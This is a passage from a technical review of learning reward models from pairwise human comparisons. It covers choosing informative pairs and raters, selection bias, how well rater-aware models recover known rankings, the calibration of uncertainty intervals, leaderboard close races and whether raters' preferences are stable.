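Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance that raters will choose the first item in each of two pairs. Raters have compared the first pair hundreds of times and chosen each item equally often, so every plausible set of rewards gives p = 50%. The entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy are both 1 bit, so the information gain is zero. For the second pair, p is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but the average entropy is 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits.

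The direct calculation gives the same answer. Before the comparison, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether p is 10% or 90%. If the rater chooses the first item, the probability that p is 90% rises from one half to 90%, which leaves 0.47 bits.

A rule that selects pairs with predictions near 50% doesn't distinguish between these pairs, and could use the whole budget on the toss-up. Houlsby and colleagues tested such a rule on artificial data with a block of noisy points where the two classes meet. The rule did poorly on that data but matched their own rule on data without noise.

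For the Gaussian process model with normal noise, they give a formula that needs only the posterior mean μ and standard deviation s of the reward gap:

h(Φ(μ/√(1 + s²))) − (C/√(C² + s²)) exp(−μ²/(2(C² + s²))), with C = √(π ln 2/2) ≈ 1.04.

For the soups in the earlier example, another comparison of A with B has an expected gain of only 0.06 bits, because raters have already compared them ten times. Comparing A with D, which nobody has tasted, has an expected gain of 0.35 bits. But only about 0.007 of those 0.35 bits concern the gap between A and B, so another comparison of A with B is about eight times as useful to a cook who just wants to know which of the two is better. Houlsby and colleagues extend their formula to such cases by averaging over the quantities that the analyst doesn't care about.

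The accuracy of the score depends on the accuracy of the posterior. On a medical dataset, Houlsby and colleagues found that the question chosen with a Laplace approximation had on average about 40% less expected information than the best available question. With expectation propagation, the loss was about 7%. The formula also accounts for only the next question. Finding the best set of questions is computationally intractable in general, though Houlsby and colleagues cite proofs that choosing one at a time can be close to optimal.

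### When errors are informative

The same pair can be worth more or less depending on who judges it. Under the rationality model, rater s chooses the better item with probability p = σ(β_s d), where d is the reward gap. One answer then carries an amount of information about d equal to

β_s² p(1 − p).

This quantity, the Fisher information, measures how precisely answers determine the gap. If many answers have total information I, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√I.

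| Reward gap | β_s = 1 | β_s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.026 |

At a gap of 0, one answer from the more consistent rater is as informative as four from the other, but at a gap of 4 the less consistent rater is more informative. The consistent rater picks the better item 98% of the time at a gap of 4 and would do so about as often at a gap of 5, so their answers give little information about its size. The other rater picks the worse item 12% of the time at a gap of 4 and 8% at a gap of 5, a difference that is easier to detect. Estimating a gap of 4 with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 230 answers from the first rater and 150 from the second. For any nonzero gap, the most informative rater is the one for whom the product of consistency and gap, β_s d, is about 2.4, which means they choose the better item 92% of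 the time.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found this effect in a simulation of restaurant recommendations. The reward was a weighted sum of cleanliness, spiciness and whether the restaurant catered for vegans, and the task was to learn the three weights. The 21 simulated raters had rationality parameters (β) from 0 to 4. At each of 100 steps, the program drew two restaurants at random and asked the rater whose answer would most reduce the expected error. Over 100 repetitions, this method learned the weights more accurately than always asking the most consistent rater, asking a random one, or asking one with β = 1.

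The program began by asking consistent raters and moved to less consistent ones as it learned. At first it didn't know which restaurant in a pair was better, and a consistent rater settles that quickly. Once the order was fairly clear, less consistent raters' errors were more useful for estimating how much better one restaurant was than the other.

This advantage disappears if only the order matters. Suppose an analyst knows that two items are 4 units apart but not which is better. An answer from a rater with β = 1 gives 0.87 bits about the order, and one from a rater with β = 0.5 gives 0.47.

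The effect also depends on knowing β, since a rater's choices on one pair determine only the product of β and the gap. Barnett and colleagues assumed every β was known. An analyst who must estimate β needs other comparisons to separate it from the gap.

Finally, it depends on the errors following the rationality model. Under the guessing model, a rater gives an attentive rater's answers with some replaced by coin flips, which can only lose information. With q_s = 0.8 and a gap of 4, such a rater makes errors 11% of the time, much like the rater with β = 0.5. Yet each answer carries only 0.002 units of information about the gap, a ninth as much as an attentive rater's. A program that treated lapses of attention as sensitivity to small differences would therefore select the wrong raters.

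### Deciding when to ask

Asking raters also takes time and money. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) study a program that must choose at each step between acting on the information it has and asking a rater, or "teacher". If it acts, it earns a reward that it can't observe. If it asks, it pays that rater's fee and learns which of two randomly drawn items the rater prefers. The program keeps a posterior over the rewards and simulates possible futures several steps ahead to choose its next step.

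In Freedman and colleagues' main test, the program recommends conferences to a student who finds some kinds of paper more relevant than others. It can ask three professors, whose βs are 0, 0.01 and 50. Each method ran for 1,000 steps on 20 versions of the problem, 25 times each. Active selection earned the highest total reward, counting early rewards more than late ones. It beat methods that collected answers for a fixed 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped asking, among others. When the program could decide when to ask but not whom, it usually failed to find the best conference.

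This test made the choice of rater unusually important. The methods with a fixed period asked only the professor with β = 0.01, who would prefer a paper type worth 8 to one worth 1 in less than 52% of comparisons. Their poor results therefore come partly from asking someone who was nearly guessing. The test also provides little evidence about learning from errors. Estimating a reward gap with a standard error of 1 takes about 40,000 answers from a rater with β = 0.01, so almost everything the program learned about relevance in 1,000 steps must have come from the professor with β = 50.

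A second simulation treats cost more realistically. The program gives people one of two vaccines or none, and three COVID-19 tests serve as the raters.

| Test | β | Cost | Information per dollar at a gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | 0.36 | $1.20 | 0.027 |
| Antigen test | 1.32 | $42 | 0.010 |
| PCR test | 2.54 | $62 | 0.026 |

Per dollar, the crude survey is as informative as the PCR test, but each test uses a step the program could have used to vaccinate someone. Active selection found the best vaccine with few tests. A method that assigned people at random and never tested them earned slightly more reward during the trial but did not identify the best vaccine.

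Freedman and colleagues also propose estimating β by having all raters judge the same pair many times. If a rater chooses the worse item with probability P, then ln(1/P − 1) equals βd. Because d is the same for everyone, the ratio of two raters' values is the ratio of their βs. In a simulation with βs of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061 after they rescaled the larger estimate to 1. That is a typical error of about 0.25, which is small enough to identify the rater who is almost guessing but too large to choose between raters with βs of 0.5 and 0.6.

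They warn that biased estimates of β could lead a program to ask some groups too rarely. A model that assumes shared rewards may classify a person with unusual taste as inconsistent. If the program then stops asking that person, it collects no more answers that could correct the estimate.

### Choosing the pair and the rater together

In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) choose the comparison and the rater in one step. They use the linear reward model r(x, y) = θᵀz and give each rater a separate β for each subject, such as law or economics. This accounts for an expert who knows chemistry but guesses about history, provided the analyst knows the βs.

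The method is a version of D-optimal design, a standard technique for planning experiments. Write Δz for the difference between the embeddings of two answers. The information collected so far about the weights θ is the matrix

H = Σ β² p(1 − p) Δz Δzᵀ,

with one term per comparison. The plausible values of θ form an ellipsoid around the estimate, and the larger the determinant of H, the smaller the ellipsoid's volume. At each step, the algorithm finds the combination of pair and rater that would increase the determinant most, asks that rater and estimates θ again.

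A new comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 plus

β² p(1 − p) × Δzᵀ H⁻¹ Δz.

The first factor is the information this rater's answer carries about the reward gap, and the second is the gap's current variance. In the earlier two-feature example, H had entries of 100 for formality and 1 for technical detail. If two answers have nearly equal rewards and differ by one unit of formality, the score for a rater with β = 1 is 0.0025. If they differ by one unit of technical detail instead, the score is 25 times as high, at 0.0625, even for a rater with β = 0.5.

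Earlier designs for choosing comparisons left out the factor p(1 − p), which depends on the unknown rewards. If the algorithm also left it out, it would always favour the most consistent rater, who has the largest β². Liu and colleagues prove that when the factor is included, the most consistent rater is not always the most informative, as Barnett and colleagues had found in simulation. Liu and colleagues take this as a reason to ask non-lawyers about legal answers. But their model assumes that everyone shares the same rewards, so non-lawyers contribute only informative errors. An argument for including other points of view would need a model in which rewards differ between raters.

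Liu and colleagues also prove that, as labels accumulate, the method's precision approaches that of the best possible design, and that choosing only the pairs or only the raters cannot do better. The second result is almost true by definition, since the joint method can choose any combination of pair and rater. The theorem doesn't establish how large the advantage is, and it assumes known βs and a fixed embedding that can express people's preferences. They report better reward estimates and better selection of answers in simulations and on several preference datasets, including PRISM, for which they estimated the βs from the raters' records.

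### Active against random choice

Houlsby and colleagues found clear gains over random choice on three preference tasks, but they derived the preferences from numerical measurements instead of collecting them from raters. *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample* used comparisons by human annotators and considered both kinds of uncertainty when choosing pairs. It reports that its method needed fewer comparisons than existing methods. Part of that advantage may come from using the items' features, which some competing methods ignored.

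The most detailed test is in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), which compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. One of them, the paper's own, tracks a posterior over 200 combinations of the network's parameters. The models learned to compare short clips of simulated movement, such as a robot walking or a hand twirling a pen. Each method started with 8 comparisons and could request 60 more from a pool of 150,000. A simulated rater answered and made mistakes in roughly 5% to 15% of cases. Zhou and Biyik measured how well each model predicted new choices as the answers came in, and averaged the results over 12 tasks.

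| Method | Gain from active over random choice | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | under 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the last layer | 0.03 | under 0.001 |
| Their subspace method | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active choice helped three of the five methods, but the gain was large only for the ensemble. How uncertainty was estimated mattered more than active choice. With active choice, the subspace method scored 0.21 higher than the Laplace approximation and 0.25 higher than dropout. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain as the scoring rule with the entropy of the prediction or with disagreement between sampled models, active choice no longer improved on random choice for the two best methods.

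Zhou and Biyik then replaced the simulated rater with labels from crowdworkers. No active version beat random choice, and none of the methods predicted the labels well. They suggest that the crowdworkers had different preferences, which a model with a single reward function can't represent. They did not test this explanation, and careless answers would also have made the labels hard to predict. In either case, information gain uses the model to estimate which part of the uncertainty an answer will remove, so the estimate will be wrong if the model is wrong about the raters.

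The case for choosing comparisons actively is therefore good when one fairly consistent person answers them and the model describes that person well. Crowds supply much of the data for reward models, and for them Zhou and Biyik's result is a reason to also collect answers to randomly chosen comparisons and check that the active method does better.

### How selection can bias the estimates

A random sample is also useful because actively choosing comparisons can bias averages of the results. Suppose a new item is exactly as good as its opponent. An analyst drops it if it loses its first comparison and otherwise compares it once more. Half the time its record is 0 wins out of 1, a quarter of the time it is 1 out of 2, and a quarter of the time it is 2 out of 2. The average share of wins is 37.5%, although the true chance is 50%, because an item that loses its first comparison gets no chance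 to offset the loss. The same bias affects raters' records if the analyst stops asking those who begin badly.

If the model is correct, choosing comparisons and raters based on earlier answers does not distort the posterior. Given those answers, which are already in the data, the choice does not depend on the unknown rewards. Its probability is therefore the same for every set of rewards and cancels out of Bayes' rule.

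This no longer holds if the selection uses the answer. Houlsby and colleagues describe an older method, the informative vector machine, which picks a useful subset from data that already have labels. In a noisy region it picked points from only one class, so its uncertainty shrank quickly but "artificially". An analyst would make the same mistake by keeping only the comparisons in which the rater's choice best fitted the current rewards.

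It also fails to hold if the model is wrong. In the earlier example with three items, 60% of raters ranked them x, y, z and 40% ranked them y, z, x. With every pair compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model put y first. But all the raters prefer y to z, so that comparison would soon become uninformative, and an active method would concentrate on closer comparisons, such as x against y. If 80% of the comparisons are between x and y and 10% are between each of the other pairs, the best-fitting rewards are 0 for x, −0.29 for y and −1.54 for z, which puts x first. The raters are the same and the data are unlimited, so the winner changes only because of which comparisons were asked.

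If the method also chooses the raters, it may send most comparisons about one kind of answer to one group of people. A difference in taste between groups can then look like a difference in quality between answers.

One remedy is to choose some of the comparisons at random and record the probability of asking each one. The analyst can then weight every comparison by the inverse of its probability, which in the example restores equal weight to the three pairs and puts y first again. This doesn't work with a method that always takes the highest-scoring pair, because the pairs it would never choose have a probability of zero. The random comparisons also provide a fair test set. Actively chosen pairs tend to be harder for the model to predict, so its accuracy on them can be well below its accuracy on ordinary pairs.

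## How accurately the models recover a known preference

Suppose three soups have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and a model estimates them as 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The order is right, which is enough for a cook who wants to serve the best one. But the gaps are far too small. Raters would choose the third soup over the first 95% of the time, while the model predicts 55%. If another group of raters produced estimates of 0.1, 0 and 0.2, the order would also be unstable. If the model gives a 95% interval for each estimate, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true value.

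A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, raters who guess shrink the estimated gaps but leave the order intact if they judge random pairs and there is plenty of data. Three studies of rater-aware models ran different tests. Shejole and colleagues compared rankings with outside measurements, and Aczel and colleagues mostly checked whether rankings survived a change of raters. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) calculated intervals for rewards when raters differ in rationality.

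| Study | Order | Gaps | Same result on resampled data | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shejole and colleagues, real judgements | yes | no | no | no |
| Aczel and colleagues, real judgements | against outside rankings, for two collections | no | yes | no |
| Aczel and colleagues, simulated coin flips | no | no | no | only for a gap of zero |
| Liu and colleagues, simulated choices | no | yes | no | yes |

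None of them tested the gaps on real judgements.

### Ages and reading levels

In FaceAge, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgements about 9,150 faces of people whose ages are known. In the reading collection, 624 workers made 11,763 judgements about 472 passages, each with a standard reading level. Shejole and colleagues fitted several models to these judgements and compared each model's ranking with the true one. Their main measure was Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one, and it averages 0 for random rankings.

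| Model | Tau, faces | Tau, passages |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.575 | 0.341 |
| BARP | 0.577 | 0.344 |
| FactorBT | 0.579 | 0.368 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.579 | 0.378 |
| BoRaEM | 0.580 | 0.370 |

Estimating the workers' reliability made almost no difference on faces. With the worst workers already removed and about 55 comparisons per face, the remaining errors largely averaged out. The gain was larger on passages, where Crowd-BT performed best. The researchers give no margins of error for tau, so the order of the rater-aware models could easily change on another dataset.

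They also calculated accuracy with each pair weighted by its true difference. For faces, this raised accuracy from 79% to 87%, which means the models' errors were mostly between people of similar ages. Weighted accuracy still tests only the order, because a model that placed a 70-year-old just above a 20-year-old would get full credit for that pair.

Tau combines errors in estimating the crowd's perception of age with the difference between that perception and true age, so the models may have recovered the crowd's shared judgement better than a tau of 0.58 suggests. For example, raters will usually judge a 50-year-old who looks 40 to be younger than a 45-year-old, however careful they are. More comparisons would give a better estimate of how old this person looks but wouldn't reduce the error about their age. With preferences, the aim is to estimate the perception itself, and there is no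 equivalent of true age to check it against.

### Adding guessers and reversers

Shejole and colleagues added simulated bad raters, up to eight for every ten real workers, each making about as many comparisons as a real worker. They ran separate tests with raters who guessed, raters who always picked the same side, raters who reversed their answers, and an equal mixture of the three. On faces, BoRaEM and the models of Jin and colleagues held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, while ordinary Bradley–Terry and BARP lost the most accuracy.

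Reversers harm the ordinary model much more than guessers do. With 0.8 guessers per real worker, real workers make 56% of the choices, so each item's margin of victory shrinks to 56% of its former size. Because there are also 1.8 times as many choices to average over, the net effect for close pairs is about the same as losing 44% of the real comparisons. With 0.8 reversers per real worker, the reversed choices cancel out most of the real ones, and the margin shrinks to 11%. The pooled choices are then about as informative as 2% of the original comparisons, or roughly 5,600 judgements for 9,150 faces.

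Rater-aware models can avoid this loss because a FaceAge worker made about 61 comparisons, which is usually enough to tell a real worker from a reverser. The models must still determine which group is right. BoRaEM relies on its positive starting βs for this, so negative ones should produce a reversed ranking. Yet the researchers report identical performance from starting values of β and −β, which would be possible only if they corrected the reversed ranking before scoring it. This correction is reasonable for FaceAge, where most workers try to answer correctly, but an analyst could not make it without knowing whether honest raters outnumbered reversers.

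### Few comparisons per rater

The same caution applies to their simulations with βs spread evenly from −1 to 1. The average β is then zero, so reversed choices cancel the others and the pooled comparisons contain hardly any information about the order. Any model that doesn't distinguish between raters is therefore bound to fail. With 100 items and 500 raters, the rater-aware models did well even at 2,000 comparisons, or four per rater. Crowd-BT was less robust than BoRaEM below about eight comparisons per rater.

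When the βs were between 0 and 1, the ordinary model had the advantage with few comparisons, and BoRaEM did better than Crowd-BT up to about 20 comparisons per rater. In both settings, Shejole and colleagues also divided 25,000 comparisons among increasing numbers of raters, from 500 to 8,000. With reversers present, every method became less accurate as the number of comparisons per rater fell from 50 to about 3, and Crowd-BT's accuracy fell fastest.

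A few choices reveal little about a rater. For a rater with β = 1 judging pairs 1 unit apart, with known rewards, the standard error of the estimated β is 0.80 after 8 choices, 0.38 after 36 and 0.23 after 100. After 8 choices, an attentive rater can look like one who is guessing. Weighting raters by such estimates adds noise, so it is worthwhile only if the raters differ a great deal.

Aczel and colleagues found the same pattern in real judgements of compressed images. BBQ and an ordinary Bayesian Bradley–Terry model did about equally well with few raters or few comparisons per rater, and BBQ became the better of the two as either number grew. Crowd-BT failed to converge with only one or two raters.

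### Repeating a ranking

Most preferences have no true ranking to compare with, so Aczel and colleagues asked how often a method would give the same answer with different raters. They simulated new studies by bootstrapping. From 112 raters, they drew 112 at random, allowing repeats, kept all their choices, and fitted the models again. They did this 10,000 times for most collections and 1,000 times for the largest. The table shows how often each method put the reference ranking's best item first.

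| Collection | Comparisons | BBQ | Crowd-BT | Bayesian Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed images, all raters | 4,074 | 99.3% | 85.5% | 75.3% |
| The same images, screened raters | 2,012 | 99.9% | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| The same images, unscreened raters | 2,062 | 61.4% | 32.4% | 23.6% |
| ConHa (image compression) | 1,531 | 77.1% | 66.6% | 57.3% |
| HUMAINE (chatbots) | 105,220 | 98.5% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

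For the images with all raters, tau was 0.921 for BBQ, Crowd-BT and the ordinary Bayesian model. The models can have the same tau despite the large differences in the table because tau gives every pair the same weight. The 28 compression methods form 378 pairs, and swapping the best two changes only one of them, which lowers tau by 0.005. If a model makes this mistake in an extra quarter of the resamples, its average tau falls by about 0.001. The first measure is therefore more useful to a developer choosing a single winner, while someone who needs the whole ranking gains almost nothing from BBQ here.

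For ConHa and three other collections, the reference was the ranking from the complete dataset, so the test measured only stability. A stable ranking can still be wrong. A method that ignored the choices and listed the items alphabetically would produce the same winner in every resample, and if nearly all raters overrate sharpened images, each resample will contain the same bias. On the complete data, all three methods ranked the same item first in each collection, and their results differed only when the raters changed.

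For the compressed images, the reference was the official leaderboard of CLIC 2024, a competition that had ranked the same methods. This is a stronger test, because a ranking that consistently differs from the leaderboard can fail it. But the leaderboard is also estimated from human choices, so it could share their biases. The HUMAINE reference is the public leaderboard of the organisation that released the comparisons, and it probably uses much of the same data.

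The image data also allow a comparison between modelling unreliable raters and excluding them. Fifty screened raters had passed tests of colour vision, contrast and attention to small differences, and had practised on training examples. With only these raters, the ordinary Bayesian model found the leaderboard's winner in 98.9% of resamples. Adding 62 unscreened raters doubled the data but reduced the figure to 75.3%. BBQ stayed above 99% in both cases, so the extra raters neither harmed nor improved its results on this measure.

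A stronger prior had a similar effect. When Aczel and colleagues raised the shape of the Gamma prior from 5 to 100, the ordinary Bayesian model found the winner in 99.5% to 100% of resamples, even without rater parameters. A strong prior keeps the λs close together, which moves the ranking towards a simple count of wins minus losses. The overall ranking became slightly worse, with tau falling from about 0.924 to 0.905. On ConHa the stronger prior helped less, raising the model's success rate at finding the winner from about 56% to 72%, still below BBQ's. BBQ's 24-point advantage on the images therefore depends partly on the prior the researchers gave the competing model. Mabyduck, which employed two of the researchers, paid for the image study.

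BBQ's quality estimates for the unscreened raters had a reported correlation of 0.72 with the raters' agreement with the final ranking. This is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because BBQ calculates quality from that agreement. A better check would be to compare the estimates with each rater's score on separate questions with known answers.

### False alarms between equal items

To test the models' intervals, Aczel and colleagues simulated two items with equal rewards. Each simulated rater made 50 comparisons by flipping a coin. The researchers counted a false alarm when the 99% intervals for the two rewards did not overlap, which would lead an analyst to declare one item better. Over 10,000 trials, BBQ and Crowd-BT gave false alarms slightly less than 1% of the time, and the ordinary Bayesian model about 0.1%. The researchers conclude that the intervals from BBQ and Crowd-BT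 are well calibrated and that those from the ordinary Bayesian model are too cautious.

Whether 1% is the right target depends on how the errors in the two rewards are related. If the model forces the rewards to sum to zero, an error that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and correct 99% intervals will fail to overlap 1% of the time. If the errors are independent and equally large, correct intervals will fail to overlap only 0.03% of the time. The Gamma priors in BBQ and the ordinary Bayesian model don't force the rewards to sum to zero. A rate of 0.1% is therefore not clear evidence that the intervals are too wide, and a rate near 1% could mean that BBQ's are too narrow. An interval for the difference between the two rewards would avoid this problem. For Crowd-BT, the paper multiplies the standard errors by 3.29, which gives a 99.9% interval. The multiplier for a 99% interval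 is 2.58.

The simulation also leaves out the situation BBQ was built for, in which the items differ and some raters are attentive while others guess. A low rate of false alarms does not show that a method can detect real differences, because intervals wide enough to overlap every time would produce no false alarms at all.

### Intervals when raters differ in rationality

Liu and colleagues estimate a reward θᵀz, as in the linear head of a reward model, together with a rationality parameter that depends on the rater's recorded characteristics x, such as age and education:

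P(rater with characteristics x prefers i to j) = σ(β(x)(r_i − r_j)), where β(x) = ψ_0(x) + γᵀψ(x).

The functions ψ_0 and ψ are known and the weights γ are not. The first term has no unknown weight, which fixes the scale of the rewards. The algorithm takes a small step to improve θ, then a small step to improve γ, and repeats. With n comparisons, the 95% interval for an answer's reward is

θᵀz ± 1.96 √(zᵀVz/n), where V = (I_θθ − I_θγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γθ)⁻¹.

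The matrix I_θθ is the average information a comparison would carry about θ if γ were known. The subtracted part accounts for having to estimate γ from the same choices, which widens the interval. These are confidence intervals, not posteriors: over many repetitions of the study, about 95% of them should contain the true reward.

In 2,000 simulated studies per setting, with three reward weights and two rationality weights, the intervals mostly did what they claimed.

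| Comparisons | Coverage, weights | Average interval length, weights | Coverage, rewards of four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95.8% | 2.55 | 91.7% to 94.3% |
| 400 | 94.8% | 1.64 | 92.2% to 92.3% |
| 600 | 95.2% | 1.26 | 94.9% to 95.3% |

With 400 comparisons, the intervals for rewards missed the true value about 8% of the time instead of 5%. Intervals with good coverage can also be too wide to be informative. All the true weights were between 0.25 and 0.5, so an interval of length 1.26 often included both negative and positive values. The average error in the weights fell as the number of comparisons grew. This is the only direct evidence in the three studies that estimated gaps approach the true ones.

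The guarantee is for large samples and depends on several assumptions:

- The reward is exactly linear in known features of the answers, and rationality is exactly linear in known features of the raters.
- The comparisons are independent, and vary enough to provide information about every weight.
- The estimates of θ and γ do not interfere with each other too much, and the algorithm starts close to the true values.
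- The number of weights stays fixed while the number of comparisons grows.

The simulated choices followed the assumed model, so the simulation could not test what happens when that model is wrong. The researchers also applied the method to PRISM, where the assumptions look doubtful and coverage cannot be checked because the true rewards are unknown. The reward has 2,048 weights, one for each number in the embedding, and the training data contain about 34,000 comparisons, or about 17 per weight. The researchers created these comparisons from scores that raters had given to the answers. If one person scores four answers, the six resulting pairs carry less information than six separate choices, because they can never contradict one another.

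The estimated effects of rater characteristics have very narrow intervals. For example, the rationality of people aged 45 to 54 exceeds that of the baseline group by 0.252, with an interval from 0.247 to 0.257. The model assumes that two people with the same recorded profile have the same β. If such people actually differed by a standard deviation of 0.3, the average for a group of 200 would have a standard error of 0.02, about eight times the standard error implied by the published interval. More comparisons from the same 1,500 people would not remove this uncertainty.

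When comparing answers from two chatbots, Liu and colleagues add the variances of the two rewards, reasoning that different language models wrote the answers independently. But both rewards use the same estimated θ, so their errors are correlated. In the earlier example with formality and technical detail, adding the variances would raise the uncertainty in the reward gap between two equally technical answers from 0.1 to 1.4. This may help explain why they found little difference between two chatbots, Zephyr and Dolly, on 805 prompts. Zephyr had only six more wins than losses, with undecided pairs counted as ties.

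They also used the lower ends of the intervals to choose the best of up to 128 answers. According to a separate reward model, these choices were better than those based on the estimates alone in 17 of 20 settings, with gains of at most about 3%. This is modest evidence that the intervals contain useful information, though a reward model's ratings may differ from a human's.

### How much data a ranking needs

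Suppose every item has m comparisons, spread over many opponents of similar quality, and the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. The standard error of the gap between two items is then about √(8/m). The table gives the resulting chance of putting two items in the right order.

| True gap | 50 comparisons per item | 200 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 84% | 98% |
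| 0.5 | 89% | 99% | almost 100% |

Halving the gap between two items quadruples the number of comparisons needed to rank them. Finding the best item can therefore take far more data than sorting good items from bad ones. If half the choices are guesses, the number needed roughly quadruples again.

Accuracy also depends on which items are compared with each other. For example, raters might make 1,000 comparisons among 11 soups of about equal quality. If they compare each soup only with the next one in a row, 100 times per pair, the standard error of the estimated difference in quality is 0.20 for neighbours and 0.63 for the two ends, because the errors accumulate along the row. If the analyst spreads the same comparisons evenly over all 55 pairs, the standard error is about 0.20 for every pair.

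Comparisons by unreliable raters may not be enough to link two groups of items. BoRaEM's equations for the rewards weight each comparison in proportion to β_s². If only a guesser has compared soups with cakes, those comparisons have zero weight and the two groups are effectively separate. Raters also have to judge some of the same items. If only one person judges the cakes, no other rater's choices can help to separate that person's β from the differences in reward between the cakes.

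The convergence theorem of Shejole and colleagues would require far more than 37 million comparisons for FaceAge, and even 37 million is about 150 times the number in the dataset. BoRaEM still did well on FaceAge. The model has only one unknown number per rater and one per item, about 13,000 in all, so FaceAge has 19 comparisons per unknown number.

### Close races at the top

Public leaderboards rank language models from large numbers of votes, and readers pay most attention to first place. First place can be uncertain even with many votes. HUMAINE has more than 100,000 comparisons among 27 chatbots, but Crowd-BT put a different chatbot first in 17% of resamples.

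If the two leading chatbots were compared 10,000 times, with 5,010 wins for A and 4,990 for B, deleting 21 of A's wins, or 0.2% of the votes, would put B first. Even before the deletion, a posterior with a flat prior would give A only a 58% chance of being better, because A's margin is 20 votes and its standard error is about 100.

If A and B meet a million times and A wins 4,000 more times than B, the margin is four standard errors and the chance that B is better is about 0.003%. Deleting 4,001 of A's wins, only 0.4% of the votes, would still reverse the order. In general, the share of votes that must be deleted to reverse the order is z/√n, where z is the margin in standard errors and n is the number of votes. This share is tiny on a leaderboard with many votes, even when the leader is clear, so the fact that deleting a few votes would change the winner does not by itself show that the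 winner is in doubt.

The small share matters more when the votes aren't independent. A company could reverse the order by adding 4,001 votes for its own chatbot. If the million votes came from 10,000 people who each voted the same way 100 times, the standard error of the margin would be 10,000 votes instead of 1,000, and A's lead of 4,000 would be well within it. Resampling people, as Aczel and colleagues did, would reveal the larger error, which resampling individual votes would miss.

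## Whether people have stable preferences to recover

Resampling people reveals how much a ranking depends on who answered, but not whether the same people would give the same answers again. The models so far mostly assume that each item has a reward for the rater, and that this reward stays the same while the rater answers. A rater's preferences are stable if they pass three tests:

- The rater gives the same answer to the same question on another occasion.
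- The rater's choices contain no cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.
- The answer doesn't depend on which item is on the left, or on which of two equivalent wordings the question uses.

Raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly will still contradict themselves on close pairs, so for them the tests apply to probabilities. The chance of choosing A over B should be the same on every occasion and under every wording, and the more likely choices should not form a cycle. The table gives the chance that each of four imaginary raters chooses A over B.

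| Rater | Monday, wording 1 | Monday, wording 2 | Friday, wording 1 | Friday, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm preference | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Near-tie | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Changed mind | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Depends on wording | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

Pooling the four columns would give 50% for every rater except the one with a firm preference. But the rater with a near-tie has a stable preference between two items of almost equal reward, and the rater who changed their mind had a clear preference on each day. Only the rater whose choice depends on the wording has no single answer to recover.

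### Repeated questions and the limit on accuracy

Suppose a rater chooses their favourite in a pair with probability p, independently each time. Two answers agree if both are the favourite or neither is, so the repeat rate is

R = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 + √(2R − 1))/2.

If R is 80%, p is 0.89. No model can predict this rater's choices correctly more than 89% of the time, however much data it has, because the best strategy is to predict the favourite every time.

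The limit is lower if p varies between pairs. A rater who is certain about 60% of pairs and flips a coin for the rest also has a repeat rate of 80% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8), but the best possible accuracy is only 80%. In general, the limit on average accuracy lies between R and the value from the formula.

Memory inflates the repeat rate. If the true repeat rate is 68% but raters remember and repeat 30% of their first answers, the observed rate is 78%, and the formula gives a limit of 87% instead of 80%. Changes in preference lower the repeat rate. Someone who firmly prefers A on Monday and B on Friday never repeats an answer, although a model given the day could predict every one. Waiting longer between questions therefore reduces the error from memory but increases the error from changing preferences.

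*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test. People compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The last two columns show the limits implied by the repeat rates.

| First answer | Same side again | Limit if p is the same for all pairs | Limit if raters are certain or toss a coin |
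|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) | 85% | 74% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) | 71% | 59% |
| Both | 51 of 75 (68%) | 80% | 68% |

With so few repeats, the margin of error around 68% is about 11 points either way, and wider if the ten people differ in consistency. The form also offered "about the same", and switching to that option counted as inconsistent. Ties made up 18% of the main judgements. If ties were equally common among the repeats, and a forced choice would have split them evenly, people would have repeated their choice 77% of the time.

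The researchers' reward model predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences of people whose choices it was not trained on. The table gives a limit on accuracy of 74% to 85% for such pairs, before any correction for ties. So it is unclear whether a better model could predict much more accurately, or whether the raters' inconsistency is already the main obstacle.

A crowd can be far more consistent than its members. If everyone independently chooses A 55% of the time, each person repeats their choice only 50.5% of the time, but two large crowds will both favour A. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertisements in chatbot answers, split its human judgements at random and compared the preferences estimated from each half. The reliability was 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones. The researchers warn that these figures are not a limit on performance. The figures also don't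 measure how often one person would repeat a choice.

### Wording, order and the form of the question

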